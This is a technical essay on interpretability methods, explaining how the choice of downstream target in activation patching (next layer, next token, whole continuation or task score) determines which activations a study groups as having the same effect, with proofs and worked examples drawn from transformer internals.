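# Choosing the downstream target that defines when two activations have the same effect

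## What it means for two activations to have the same effect

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new vector. The network's activation at a given point is the vector it holds there. Many different activations can lead to the same behaviour, so a large part of explaining a network is finding out which differences between activations matter. A direct way to do this is to set the network to one activation, then to another, and compare what the network computes afterwards. If nothing differs, the two activations can count as one state.

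Whether two activations have the same effect depends on the target, which is where the effect is measured. The target could be the next layer, the next word a language model produces, everything it goes on to write, or its score on a test. Two activations can have the same effect on one target and different effects on another, so the choice of target determines which activations are grouped together and therefore which high-level variables a study will report.

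### Networks, patching and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding. Every attention head and MLP block then takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. An attention head brings in information from the current and earlier positions, while an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. The stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the outputs added so far. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the components have no other channel between layers or positions.

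After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

The KL divergence is a common measure of how far one next-token distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the sum over all tokens of p times the natural logarithm of p/q, measured in nats, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) scores a change to a hidden state by how much of the KL divergence from an intended distribution it removes. It calculates the divergence over only the 100 tokens with the highest logits under the intended distribution. This restriction is part of the readout,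 the function of the output that is being compared.

Patching an activation means overwriting it during a run, usually with a value saved from a run on another prompt, and observing what changes downstream. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves, say, the output of an MLP block, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces that block's output with the saved one, and compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Because the prompts share their language and grammar, a shift towards "Paris" is evidence of where the model handles the landmark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four things the experimenter has to choose, namely a clean input, a corrupted input, the site of the patch and a scalar metric.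 The choice of metric determines which patches count as having no effect.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Li and Subramani find circuits by using a fast method to estimate the effect of patching each component, then keeping the top 1% to 30% of components. Their graphs have 234 to 1,188 nodes when each node is an attention head or an MLP block, and up to 350,208 when each node is a single MLP neuron.

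### Grouping causes by their effects

The method of sorting states by what they cause goes by the name of causal feature learning, and it began with images. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, wanted to say what it is in a picture that causes some behaviour, such as a person's judgement or a neuron's firing. Single pixels make a poor answer. Features of the image are better, but someone has to say which features. Their proposal is to compare images by what happens when an experimenter puts them in place. Write T for the behaviour and man(I = i) for the act of changing the image to i while leaving the rest of the world alone. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class when

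P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

The classes become the values of a new variable, the visual cause of T. This is a macro-variable, meaning that each of its values stands for a set of micro-states, which here are particular arrangements of pixels.

The definition refers to manipulation because an image feature can predict T without causing it. In the running example, a hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar into some images and, separately, makes T more likely. Another toss puts in a horizontal bar, which itself makes T more likely. Both bars therefore predict T, but painting a vertical bar into an image doesn't affect the coin, so the probability of T doesn't change. So there are two causal classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one, although observation alone would divide the images further. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in a set of cases of measure zero,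 images with the same observed relation to T also have the same causal effect on it. An experimenter then needs only one manipulation per observational class. This saving matters less for neural networks since, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and set the internal values with perfect precision.

Grouping by effect also avoids a problem that macro-variables defined in other ways can have. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of an average of two quantities. There are many ways to raise the average, and if only one of the quantities influences the outcome, raising it has no single effect. Temperature works better. In an example from *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024), one can control the pressure on the walls of a room by considering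 only temperature and ignoring the velocities of some 10²³ particles. Every member of a causal class has the same effect on T by construction, so it does not matter which member an intervention uses.

All of this holds relative to T, which must be supplied because the method does not discover which behaviour is worth explaining. In later work, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) loosened this requirement without removing it. They start from raw measurements of the outcome instead of a ready-made behaviour, and they also group the outcomes, putting two in the same group when they are equally likely under every manipulation. They tried this on 10,000 images and 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar set off a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar set off a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. The algorithm recovered a cause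 with four values (one bar, the other, both, neither) and an effect with four corresponding values. It also ignored a strong rhythm, unrelated to the images, in half of the neurons. Still, the experimenters chose to record those 100 neurons, and other recordings could have led to a different grouping of the images. The method of Simoes and colleagues likewise compresses a cause while keeping control over "a specified target variable".

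Effect equivalence between activations is a relation between causes, because the activations are what the experimenter sets. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, call the relation between causes "causal equivalence" and use "effect equivalence" only for the grouping of outcomes.

### The definition for activations

In a network, an activation takes the place of the image and patching takes the place of the manipulation. Let h and h′ be two values that the activation at some site could take. Write T(do(h), c) for the value of the target when the network runs in context c with the site set to h. The context is everything else in the run: the prompt, the activations at other positions, the outputs of other components. Then h and h′ are effect-equivalent for the target T, over a set of contexts C, when

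T(do(h), c) = T(do(h′), c) for every c in C.

An AND gate shows why the definition must include the set C. The first input is the activation, the second is the context, and the output is the target, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

| First input | Output if the second input is 0 | Output if the second input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If C contains only the context in which the second input is 0, the two values of the first input are equivalent, because the output is 0 either way. They are not equivalent if C also contains the context in which the second input is 1.

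Heimersheim and Nanda show how this can mislead a patching experiment. If a component computes the AND of two others, patching the clean value of one input into a corrupted run has no effect, because the other input is still corrupted. An experimenter who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the patched input doesn't matter. Patching its corrupted value into a clean run would show that it does. With an OR gate, only the clean-into-corrupted patch has an effect.

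Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, come closest to the definition above. They call a change v null, for a function ψ and a set X of activations, when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. They then add contexts and build a small network that has a less obvious version of the AND gate's problem. Two of its hidden states, (0.25, 0, 0, 0) from an ordinary input and (0, 0, 0.5, 0) from a patched one, both lead to the prediction "class A" as long as a certain context variable stays below 0.75. At 0.9, the ordinary state still gives A but the patched one gives C. Grant and colleagues call such differences dormant behavioural changes. They concede that detecting them would require testing all possible contexts, which is infeasible, so a claim of equivalence covers only the contexts tested.

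Causal feature learning averages over hidden background causes, whereas the definition for activations requires agreement in each context separately. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the second input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is 1 half the time whatever the first input is. Averaging therefore puts both values of the first input into one class, even though they give opposite outputs for each value of the second input. A study that reports only mean effects over many prompts could likewise group activations whose effects differ on individual prompts.

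The boundary between activation and context also depends on how much the experimenter patches. Geiger and colleagues describe a small model of AND whose two middle variables hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so neither variable corresponds to a single input. If the experimenter patches both variables together, no context remains, because the output depends on nothing else. The four possible vectors then fall into two classes, one containing only the vector for inputs (1, 1) and the other containing the remaining three.

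The distance between two activations is a poor guide to whether they have the same effect. Grant and colleagues point out that when the target is the product of the activation with the next weight matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the target, however long v is. Similar activations can also have different effects. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports experiments that swapped residual-stream activations between two contexts of the same word. Final-layer activations that looked similar still carried different information, and the swap changed the predictions.

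Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, define a parallel relation between inputs, relative to an "analyst-selected" computation, and cite the Myhill–Nerode theorem as a precedent. The theorem is an exact case of the same idea in computer science. It concerns machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every continuation gives the same result for both, so the continuation corresponds to the context. If the machine accepts strings with an even number of 1s, there are two classes, beginnings with an even number of 1s and beginnings with an odd number. According to the theorem, for any language a finite automaton can recognise, these classes are exactly the states of the smallest deterministic automaton that recognises it.

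### Partitions and macro-variables

Because equivalence is defined by equality, every activation belongs to exactly one class, the set of all activations equivalent to it. These classes partition the activations, and a variable whose value is the class is a macro-variable. Geiger and colleagues call the step from the original values to the classes a value merge. They illustrate this with an example from philosophy, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If pecking is the target, crimson and scarlet merge into one value because the bird pecks at both.

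Partition A refines partition B when any two activations in the same group in A are also in the same group in B. Adding contexts always gives a partition that refines the old one, because two activations that agree in every context of the larger set also agree in every context of the smaller one. Similarly, the result about images is that the observational partition almost always refines the causal one.

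Requiring exactly equal effects is a demanding standard. In an invented example, Kinney and Watson give Marlboro smokers a 69.8% chance of dying between 70 and 90 and smokers of other brands a 70.2% chance, and strict causal feature learning puts the two groups in separate classes. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, note the extreme case, in which every micro-state has a different effect and every class has a single member. Activations are vectors of real numbers, so something close to this is likely whenever the target is also a vector of real numbers. A tolerance, such as a KL divergence below some threshold, relaxes the standard but does not by itself define a partition, because near-equality is not transitive. For example, h may be close enough to h′, and h′ to h″, while h and h″ are too far apart. A partition also requires a rule for drawing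 the boundaries, such as a clustering algorithm.

### Four candidate targets

In a language model the main candidates for T are the following, and some of them draw finer distinctions than others.

- Next layer: the activation that the following layer computes.
- Next-token output: the logits or probabilities for the token that comes next.
- Whole generated sequence: the distribution over complete continuations, whose exact KL divergence, as *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) notes, requires an expectation over generated prefixes.
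- Task performance: a score such as accuracy, which Li and Subramani use, or the utility of the outcome to some agent, as in Kinney and Watson.

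## Which targets give finer groupings than which

A network computes its later quantities from its earlier ones, so one target often determines another. In a simple stack of layers, the next layer's activation determines the output, so two activations that produce the same next-layer activation must also produce the same output. The next layer's grouping is therefore at least as fine as the output's. The same reasoning ranks most pairs of the four candidate targets by fineness. It does not rank next-token output against task performance, and it fails for the next layer when the patched activation also affects the output through a path that bypasses that layer.

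### The refinement rule

Let A and B be two targets for the same patched activation and the same set of contexts C. Suppose that A and the context together determine B, meaning that some function G satisfies

B(do(h), c) = G(A(do(h), c), c)

for every activation h and every context c in C. Then A's partition refines B's.

To prove this, take any two activations h and h′ in the same class of A, so that A(do(h), c) = A(do(h′), c) for every c in C. Applying G to both sides, with the same c, gives B(do(h), c) = B(do(h′), c) for every c in C. So h and h′ are also in the same class of B.

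The rule requires the patch to leave the context unchanged, because c is the same on both sides. If patching h also altered an activation at another position, and B depended on that activation, two patches could have the same effect on A but different effects on B.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small feedforward network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), which is deterministic given the input and the intervention. Setting H₁ to h makes the next layer f₂(h) and the output f₃(f₂(h)). Here G is f₃, so if two values h and h′ of H₁ give the same next layer, f₂(h) = f₂(h′), they also give the same output.

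The converse fails wherever G gives the same result for two different values of A. In a small network from Grant and colleagues, for example, the score is the sum of three hidden units. One ordinary input gives the hidden values (0, 0.5, 0), and one patched activation gives (0, 0, 0.5). Both sum to 0.5, so the two activations are equivalent when the score is the target but not when the hidden layer is. The difference matters to anyone studying the mechanism, because no ordinary input in the example activates the third unit. If G gives a different result for each value that A actually takes, the two partitions are identical.

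The rule holds for exact equality but can fail when a tolerance is allowed. Suppose the output is 1 when the next layer is positive and 0 otherwise. Next-layer values of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close, but their outputs are 1 and 0. A tolerance on A carries over to B only if there is a limit on how much G can magnify differences. If G never magnifies a difference by more than a factor of K, then agreement on A to within ε guarantees agreement on B to within Kε.

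Graded scores may also hide an ordering that exact equality would show. Asiaee tested how well a simplified model matched a handwritten-digit classifier when hidden units were swapped between pairs of images. The full output distribution determines the predicted digit, so the distribution is the finer target. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, the match was between 0.94 and 0.99 whether scored by predicted digit or by KL divergence, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At 50%, the match was 0.674 by predicted digit and 0.578 by KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap.

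### When the next layer is a complete cut

The rule applies to the next layer only if the output is a function of that layer, which depends on the routes by which the patched activation can influence the output. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first changes the second for at least one setting of all the other variables. If we draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, a set of quantities is a complete cut when every chain of arrows from h to the output passes through at least one member of the set.

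If the cut is complete, the function G exists. To show this, we can calculate the output by working backwards along the arrows. We stop at any quantity in the cut, because its value is known, and at any quantity that h does not influence, because it is part of the context. We never reach h, because that would require a chain of arrows from h to the output that misses the cut. In a network without loops the search must also end, so the values in the cut and the context determine the output.

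For a transformer, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove that the residual vectors at all positions of any one layer fix the next-token distribution. Their argument follows a block step by step:

1. The block normalises each residual vector and multiplies it by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each head.
2. Each head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and uses the results as weights to average the values.
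3. The block adds the heads' output to the residual vector, then computes the MLP's output from the result and adds that too.

A model computes each layer's residual vectors from only the previous layer's residual vectors, their positions and the frozen weights, so the vectors at one layer determine those at every later layer and the logits. Qasim and colleagues also copied residual vectors between runs on different tasks, in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The KL divergence between the patched and original output distributions was zero at every layer.

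The result requires the target to include the next-layer vectors at all positions. Patching an activation in the middle of a prompt can also change the next-layer vectors at later positions, because attention carries its influence there. A target that covers just the patched position captures the patch's whole effect on the next token only when that position is the last one.

#### A single head or MLP as the target

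The output of one attention head is not a complete cut, even though the head belongs to the next block. The head only adds to the residual stream, which leaves h in place, so h can reach later layers without passing through the head.

The normalisation that Qasim and colleagues describe divides a residual vector by its root-mean-square size, so h and 2h become the same vector and every head in the block gives the same output for both. A study that took the heads as its target would therefore put h and 2h in one class, even though the model's outputs for them can differ. For example, suppose that the stream has only two numbers, that h = (1, 0), and that the heads together add (0, 1). The stream becomes (1, 1) for h and (2, 1) for 2h. After the next normalisation, ignoring learned scale factors, these are (1, 1) and about (1.26, 0.63), so the MLP receives different inputs.

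The same problem arises if the target is the output of an MLP. In both cases, including in the target the full residual vector after the addition solves this problem for the next token.

#### Keys and values during generation

A cut that is complete for the next token can be incomplete for the rest of the text. After generating a token, the model processes it at a new position, where attention uses the keys and values from earlier positions. The block that turns h into the next residual vector also computes some of these keys and values directly from h, so h can affect later tokens without going through the next residual vector.

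When the experimenter patches the last position of a prompt, a complete cut for the whole continuation therefore consists of the next residual vector at that position and the keys and values that the block computes from h. The next residual vector determines the keys and values in deeper blocks, so the cut does not need to list them separately. Those in earlier blocks are part of the context because the patch does not affect them. In Gemma 3-4B, using the dimensions from Qasim and colleagues, the residual vector has 2,560 numbers and one layer's keys and values add 2,048.

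A task in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows how much can depend on this route. Each sequence begins with random tokens. The rest come from whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the random part. A two-layer transformer can solve the task if its first layer records at each position whether the preceding token was "A", and its second layer looks up these records from later positions.

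Here h is the residual vector after the first layer, at a position in the random part. The vector after the second layer at that position serves only to predict the next token, which is random. The record affects later predictions only through the second layer's keys and values. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the training signal that runs back from later positions, the models could not learn the task.

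### The order of the four targets

From here on, the next-layer target includes everything through which an activation can affect the whole continuation, including keys and values. This target therefore determines the distribution over generated sequences, so grouping activations by it is at least as fine as grouping them by that distribution.

The sequence distribution determines the next-token distribution, because the probability that the next token is "Paris" is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with "Paris". It also determines the distribution of any score computed from the text, since the probability of a pass is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that pass. The sequence partition therefore refines both the next-token partition and the task partition, provided the model samples from its own probabilities, because always taking the top token would discard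 the rest of the distribution.

A tolerance on the KL divergence between two sequence distributions also applies to their next-token distributions. The sequence divergence equals the next-token divergence plus the expected divergence of everything after that token. The second term cannot be negative, so the next-token divergence cannot exceed the sequence divergence.

#### From one token to the whole sequence

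There are intermediate targets between the next token and the whole sequence. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) group the histories of a random process by the distribution of the next symbol, then of the next two, then three, and so on. Each partition refines the one before. In the limit, two histories share a class only if they have the same distribution over futures of every length. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, this limit is the coarsest partition that keeps all the information about the future, leaving aside cases of measure zero. The sequence partition is the counterpart for activations, because any coarser grouping would combine activations that produce different distributions over texts.

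The difference between two states may appear only after several steps. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal move. The paper gives an example of two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of length 29 do not distinguish the boards. A target that recorded only the legal next moves would group the two boards together.

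Comparing next-token distributions in enough contexts groups activations the same way as comparing distributions over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens so far. If two activations give the same next-token distribution now and after every continuation the model could produce, they therefore give the same distribution over texts. Vafa and colleagues similarly prove that a model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid sequence must also allow exactly the legal sequences.

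How much the next-token and sequence partitions differ in a trained model has to be measured. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on the board game Othello and estimated how much the training signal from later positions had contributed to its representation of individual squares. For squares that do not affect which moves are legal next, the 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05, while for squares that do, it was −1.99 to 0.66. So the model learned distinctions with no bearing on the next move partly because they helped with later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found less of this in models of natural language, where the features that helped with the next token were generally the ones that helped later. This suggests the two partitions may be closer for ordinary text than for Othello, though shared features do not make them equal.

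#### Next token and task performance

Neither the next-token partition nor the task partition refines the other in general. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 5, the score is 1 for a correct answer, and three activations lead to the following replies:

| Activation | Reply | First token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | It is 12 | It | 1 |
| h₂ | It is 13 | It | 0 |
| h₃ | 12 | 12 | 1 |

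The next-token target groups h₁ with h₂, and the task target groups h₁ with h₃. However, the next-token partition refines the task partition when the task is scored on the next token alone, as in a multiple-choice test that accepts a single letter, because the next-token distribution then determines the distribution of the score.

Chalupka and colleagues simulated neurons that respond to horizontal bars with a pulse and to vertical bars with a rhythm. Recording only the pulse divides the images into those with and without a horizontal bar, while recording only the rhythm divides them into those with and without a vertical bar. An image with both bars is therefore in the same class as an image with only a horizontal bar when the target is the pulse, but in a different class when the target is the rhythm.

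Chalupka and colleagues combine such partitions by taking their product, the coarsest partition that refines both. Two images share a class in the product only if they share one in both original partitions. Here the product restores the four classes found from the full recording. An experimenter who cares about both the next token and the task can combine those two partitions of activations in the same way. The sequence partition always refines this product and is usually much finer, since many different texts can share a first token and a score.

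### A worked example with four bits

In this example, a network's activation h consists of four bits (a, b, c, d), so it has 16 possible states. The next layer drops d and writes c twice, with opposite signs, giving (a, b, c, −c). The network generates two tokens from these four numbers. Token 1 is the sum of the first, third and fourth numbers, a + c − c = a. Token 2 is the second number, b. The network passes the task when token 2 is 1. It has no residual connection to carry d forward and no other input, so the next layer is a complete cut and there is only one context.

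The table below arranges all 16 states by the text they produce, writing each state as abcd.

| | Token 2 is 0 (task failed) | Token 2 is 1 (task passed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Token 1 is 0** | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011 | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111 |
| **Token 1 is 1** | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 |

The rows are the next-token classes and the columns are the task classes. Both of these partitions have two classes of eight states, but neither refines the other, because every row shares states with both columns. Each cell is one class of the sequence partition, because its four states produce the same two tokens. The next-layer target splits each cell into two pairs according to c. For example, in the top left cell, 0000 and 0001 give (0, 0, 0, 0) at the next layer, while 0010 and 0011 give (0, 0, 1, −1).

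An experimenter looking for a circuit could flip one bit of h at a time and keep the paths of the bits that change the target. Flipping a changes the next layer, the text and token 1, but not the task result. Flipping b changes the next layer, the text and the task result, but not token 1. Flipping c changes only the next layer, and flipping d changes nothing. The four targets therefore lead to four different circuits for the same network:

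| Target | What fixes the class | Number of classes | Circuit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next layer | a, b and c | 8 | Paths for a, b and c |
| Whole sequence | a and b | 4 | Paths for a and b |
| Next token | a | 2 | Path for a |
| Task performance | b | 2 | Path for b |

If the task depended on token 1 instead, the next-token and task targets would give the same classes and the same circuit.

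The path for c is the hardest to judge, because c influences later computation but its two contributions cancel. Patching only one copy would break the cancellation. For example, starting from 0000, changing the third number to 1 while leaving the fourth at 0 makes the sum for token 1 equal to 1. Whether c appears in a circuit for the output therefore depends on whether the experimenter patches the whole activation or individual connections.

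Trained language models also show partial cancellation, partly because later components compensate for a change (self-repair). *AtP* (2024) studies a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component. The method can miss a component when the gradient of its direct effect on the output cancels the gradient of its effects through other components. Two of the components the method underestimated most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, while the median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. Setting the gradient to zero at a downstream layer that contributes to the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation and recovers many of the missed components.

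A small change to the example makes the cut incomplete. Suppose that token 2 also depends directly on d, as a later token can depend on keys and values computed from h, and that it is 1 when exactly one of b and d is 1. The next layer is still (a, b, c, −c). States 0000 and 0001 have the same next-layer activations but now produce the texts 00 and 01, so the next-layer partition no longer refines the sequence partition. The sequence partition does not refine the next-layer partition either, because 0000 and 0101 produce the same text from different next-layer activations. The next layer still has eight classes and the sequence four, so a partition with more classes does not necessarily refine one with fewer. Adding d to the next-layer target completes the cut and makes the next-layer partition refine the sequence partition again, but it also puts each of the 16 states in its own class.

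## Taking the next layer as the target

The next layer is the only one of the four targets whose classes an experimenter can often work out from the weights alone. These classes depend on what "the next layer" includes. A plain layer can merge many activations, the full residual vector merges almost none, and a single attention head is unaffected by most input directions.

### Classes in a plain layer

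A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Two activations x and x′ give the same result exactly when W(x − x′) = 0, so their difference lies in the null space of W. If x has n entries and W has rank r, the null space has n − r dimensions, and a singular value decomposition of W gives a basis for it.

Many layers then apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. This merges more activations, because a unit gives the same output for any two values at or below zero. For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and two units, which compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₃ − 1).

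| Activation | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 0, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (2, 1, 0.5) | (3, −0.5) | (3, 0) |
| (2, 1, −4) | (3, −5) | (3, 0) |

The first two activations are equivalent because they differ by (1, −1, 0), which is in the null space. The last two are equivalent only because of the ReLU. To find the class of an activation, we list the units that it puts above zero. The class contains every activation that gives those units the same values and keeps the others at or below zero. The class of (2, 1, 3) is a line, while the class of (2, 1, 0.5) is a half-plane, since x₃ can take any value up to 1.

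In a wide layer, the ReLU can matter more than the null space. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP and a residual stream of 768 numbers, so the MLP's input matrix may have no null space apart from zero. But if the neurons used a ReLU and only 300 were above zero for some activation, the class of activations with the same effect would have at least 468 dimensions. GPT-2 actually uses GELU, which gets close to zero for large negative inputs without reaching it, so the merging is only approximate.

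These classes help when an experimenter wants to know which differences a layer could respond to. They can also expose a misleading patch. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron added to a language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but it has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. However, an experimenter who patches a direction at 45 degrees to both this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural can make gender appear to control the verb.

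For example, each activation can be written as (gender, number), where a number of −0.5 means singular and 0.5 means plural. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). The experimenter takes the sum of the two coordinates from "the woman" and keeps their difference from "the man". The result is (0, 0.5), so the model now predicts a plural verb, although both subjects are singular. The next-layer classes reveal the problem because the two original activations differ only in gender, the inert neuron, so they are equivalent and fully swapping one for the other would change nothing.

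Sutter and colleagues found similar effects in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They also report that some researchers regard patches that exploit a null space as illusions, while others reply that using a null space is not in itself a fault. The check would be less clear-cut in a trained model than in this example, because few directions there have no effect at all.

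### Why the full residual vector separates almost everything

In a transformer with the context fixed, the next residual vector at the patched position is x + m(x), where m(x) is everything the block adds. Two different activations can produce the same next residual vector only if m exactly cancels the difference between them.

Two different activations x and x′ cannot satisfy x + m(x) = x′ + m(x′) when m has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, meaning that m(x) and m(x′) are always at most L times as far apart as x and x′. If the two sums are equal, then x − x′ = m(x′) − m(x), so the distance between x and x′ is at most L times itself. Since L is below 1, that distance must be zero, so every class is a single point.

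In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) used this condition to build image classifiers whose layers they could run backwards. To recover x from y = x + m(x), they start with a guess and repeatedly replace it with y − m(guess) until it converges to x. They also prove that the distance between two activations after such a layer is at least 1 − L times the distance before it. If L is 0.5, activations that are 1 apart stay at least 0.5 apart. Allowing a tolerance of ε on the next layer would therefore treat two activations as having the same effect only if they are within ε/(1 − L) of each other.

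The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and ordinary training does not enforce it. When Behrmann and colleagues trained the same architecture without the constraint, they could recover the inputs of a network trained on handwritten digits, but not of networks trained on small colour photographs. A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence that a network is not invertible than a pair of inputs with the same output, because the iteration can fail to converge even when an inverse exists.

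*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the same condition to attention. Standard transformer blocks probably violate it for some activations, partly because of the normalisation at their input. With the usual settings, normalisation can magnify small differences by a factor of about 300 when the numbers in the vector are nearly equal.

A block can violate the condition and still produce only small classes. For example, if the stream is a single number x and m(x) = −2 tanh(x), then x + m(x) is 0 at x = 0 and at about ±1.92, so these three isolated points form one class. A larger class requires m to cancel x over a whole region. If m(x) = −ReLU(x), for instance, x + m(x) is 0 for every positive x. The cancellation must be exact, because two activations stay in separate classes even if the block removes 90% of the difference between them.

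### One-to-one on prompts and one-to-one on activations

A separate result concerns prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" refers to the random choice of the model's initial weights. The proof has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
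2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights onto a set of measure zero, so training preserves the separation.

The proof covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, but not ReLU. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two identical. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

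A function can be one-to-one on prompts without being one-to-one on all activations. There are finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, but the possible activations fill a continuous space. For example, the function that keeps only the first of two numbers sends many points in the plane to the same value, yet it gives different results for (1, 0), (2, 5) and (3, 1). Nikolaou and colleagues note that individual transformer components are not one-to-one as functions on vectors.

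The result also applies to complete runs on different prompts. It does not cover patching activations from two prompts into the run of a third, where the keys and values at earlier positions come from the third prompt, so it neither proves nor rules out that two patched activations are effect-equivalent. It does show that comparing natural runs for exact equality will put every prompt in its own class. Comparing outputs instead would not help, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions.

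### What layer normalisation discards

Larger classes return if the target is one component's view of the residual stream instead of the whole stream. In GPT-2, every attention layer and MLP first applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm) to its input. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes it as

LayerNorm(a) = g ⊙ (a − μ1) / √(σ² + ε) + b,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in a, 1 is the vector of all ones, g and b are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small constant, usually 0.00001.

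Subtracting the mean discards the part of a that lies along the all-ones vector. If ε is zero, dividing by the standard deviation discards the length of what remains. For example, (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (2, 4, 6) all become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned scaling and shift. The class of a is then the half-plane of vectors αa + β1 with α positive.

When ε is above zero, the length slightly affects the normalised vector. If a has variance 1, doubling it changes the normalised vector by about 4 parts in a million. Strictly, this puts a and 2a in different classes, although almost any tolerance would put them in the same class. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, does not subtract the mean, so it discards only the length.

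The discarded mean may matter little for activations that occur naturally. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) finds that removing the mean is redundant once a model is trained. But a patch can still move an activation far along the all-ones vector, and this would not change the output of any component that starts with LayerNorm.

### What a single attention head can read

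In GPT-2 small, an attention head's query, key and value have 64 numbers each. Stacking the three matrices that produce them from the normalised input gives one matrix with 192 rows and 768 columns. Its rank is at most 192, so its null space has at least 768 − 192 = 576 dimensions. Adding any vector from this null space to the normalised input leaves the head's query, key and value unchanged. LayerNorm removes the mean, so normalised inputs span only 767 dimensions and can differ in at least 575 independent directions without affecting the head.

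The classes are larger still if the target is the head's output at the patched position. At the first position of a prompt, for instance, a head can attend only to that position, so its output depends on the value alone. At least 704 of the 768 directions then have no effect on the output.

Directions that have no effect on one head may still affect other heads in the layer. Four heads have 4 × 192 = 768 rows between them, which is enough to cover every direction, and each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads. Adding heads to the target may therefore soon make the classes nearly as small as those of the full residual vector.

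Whether a head preserves a distinction is partly a matter of degree. Murphy (2026), in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, added noise wherever GPT-2 small's components read the residual stream, then fine-tuned the model to match the original's outputs. In the resulting model, each activation produces a spread of possible readings, and the less two spreads overlap, the better a component can distinguish the activations.

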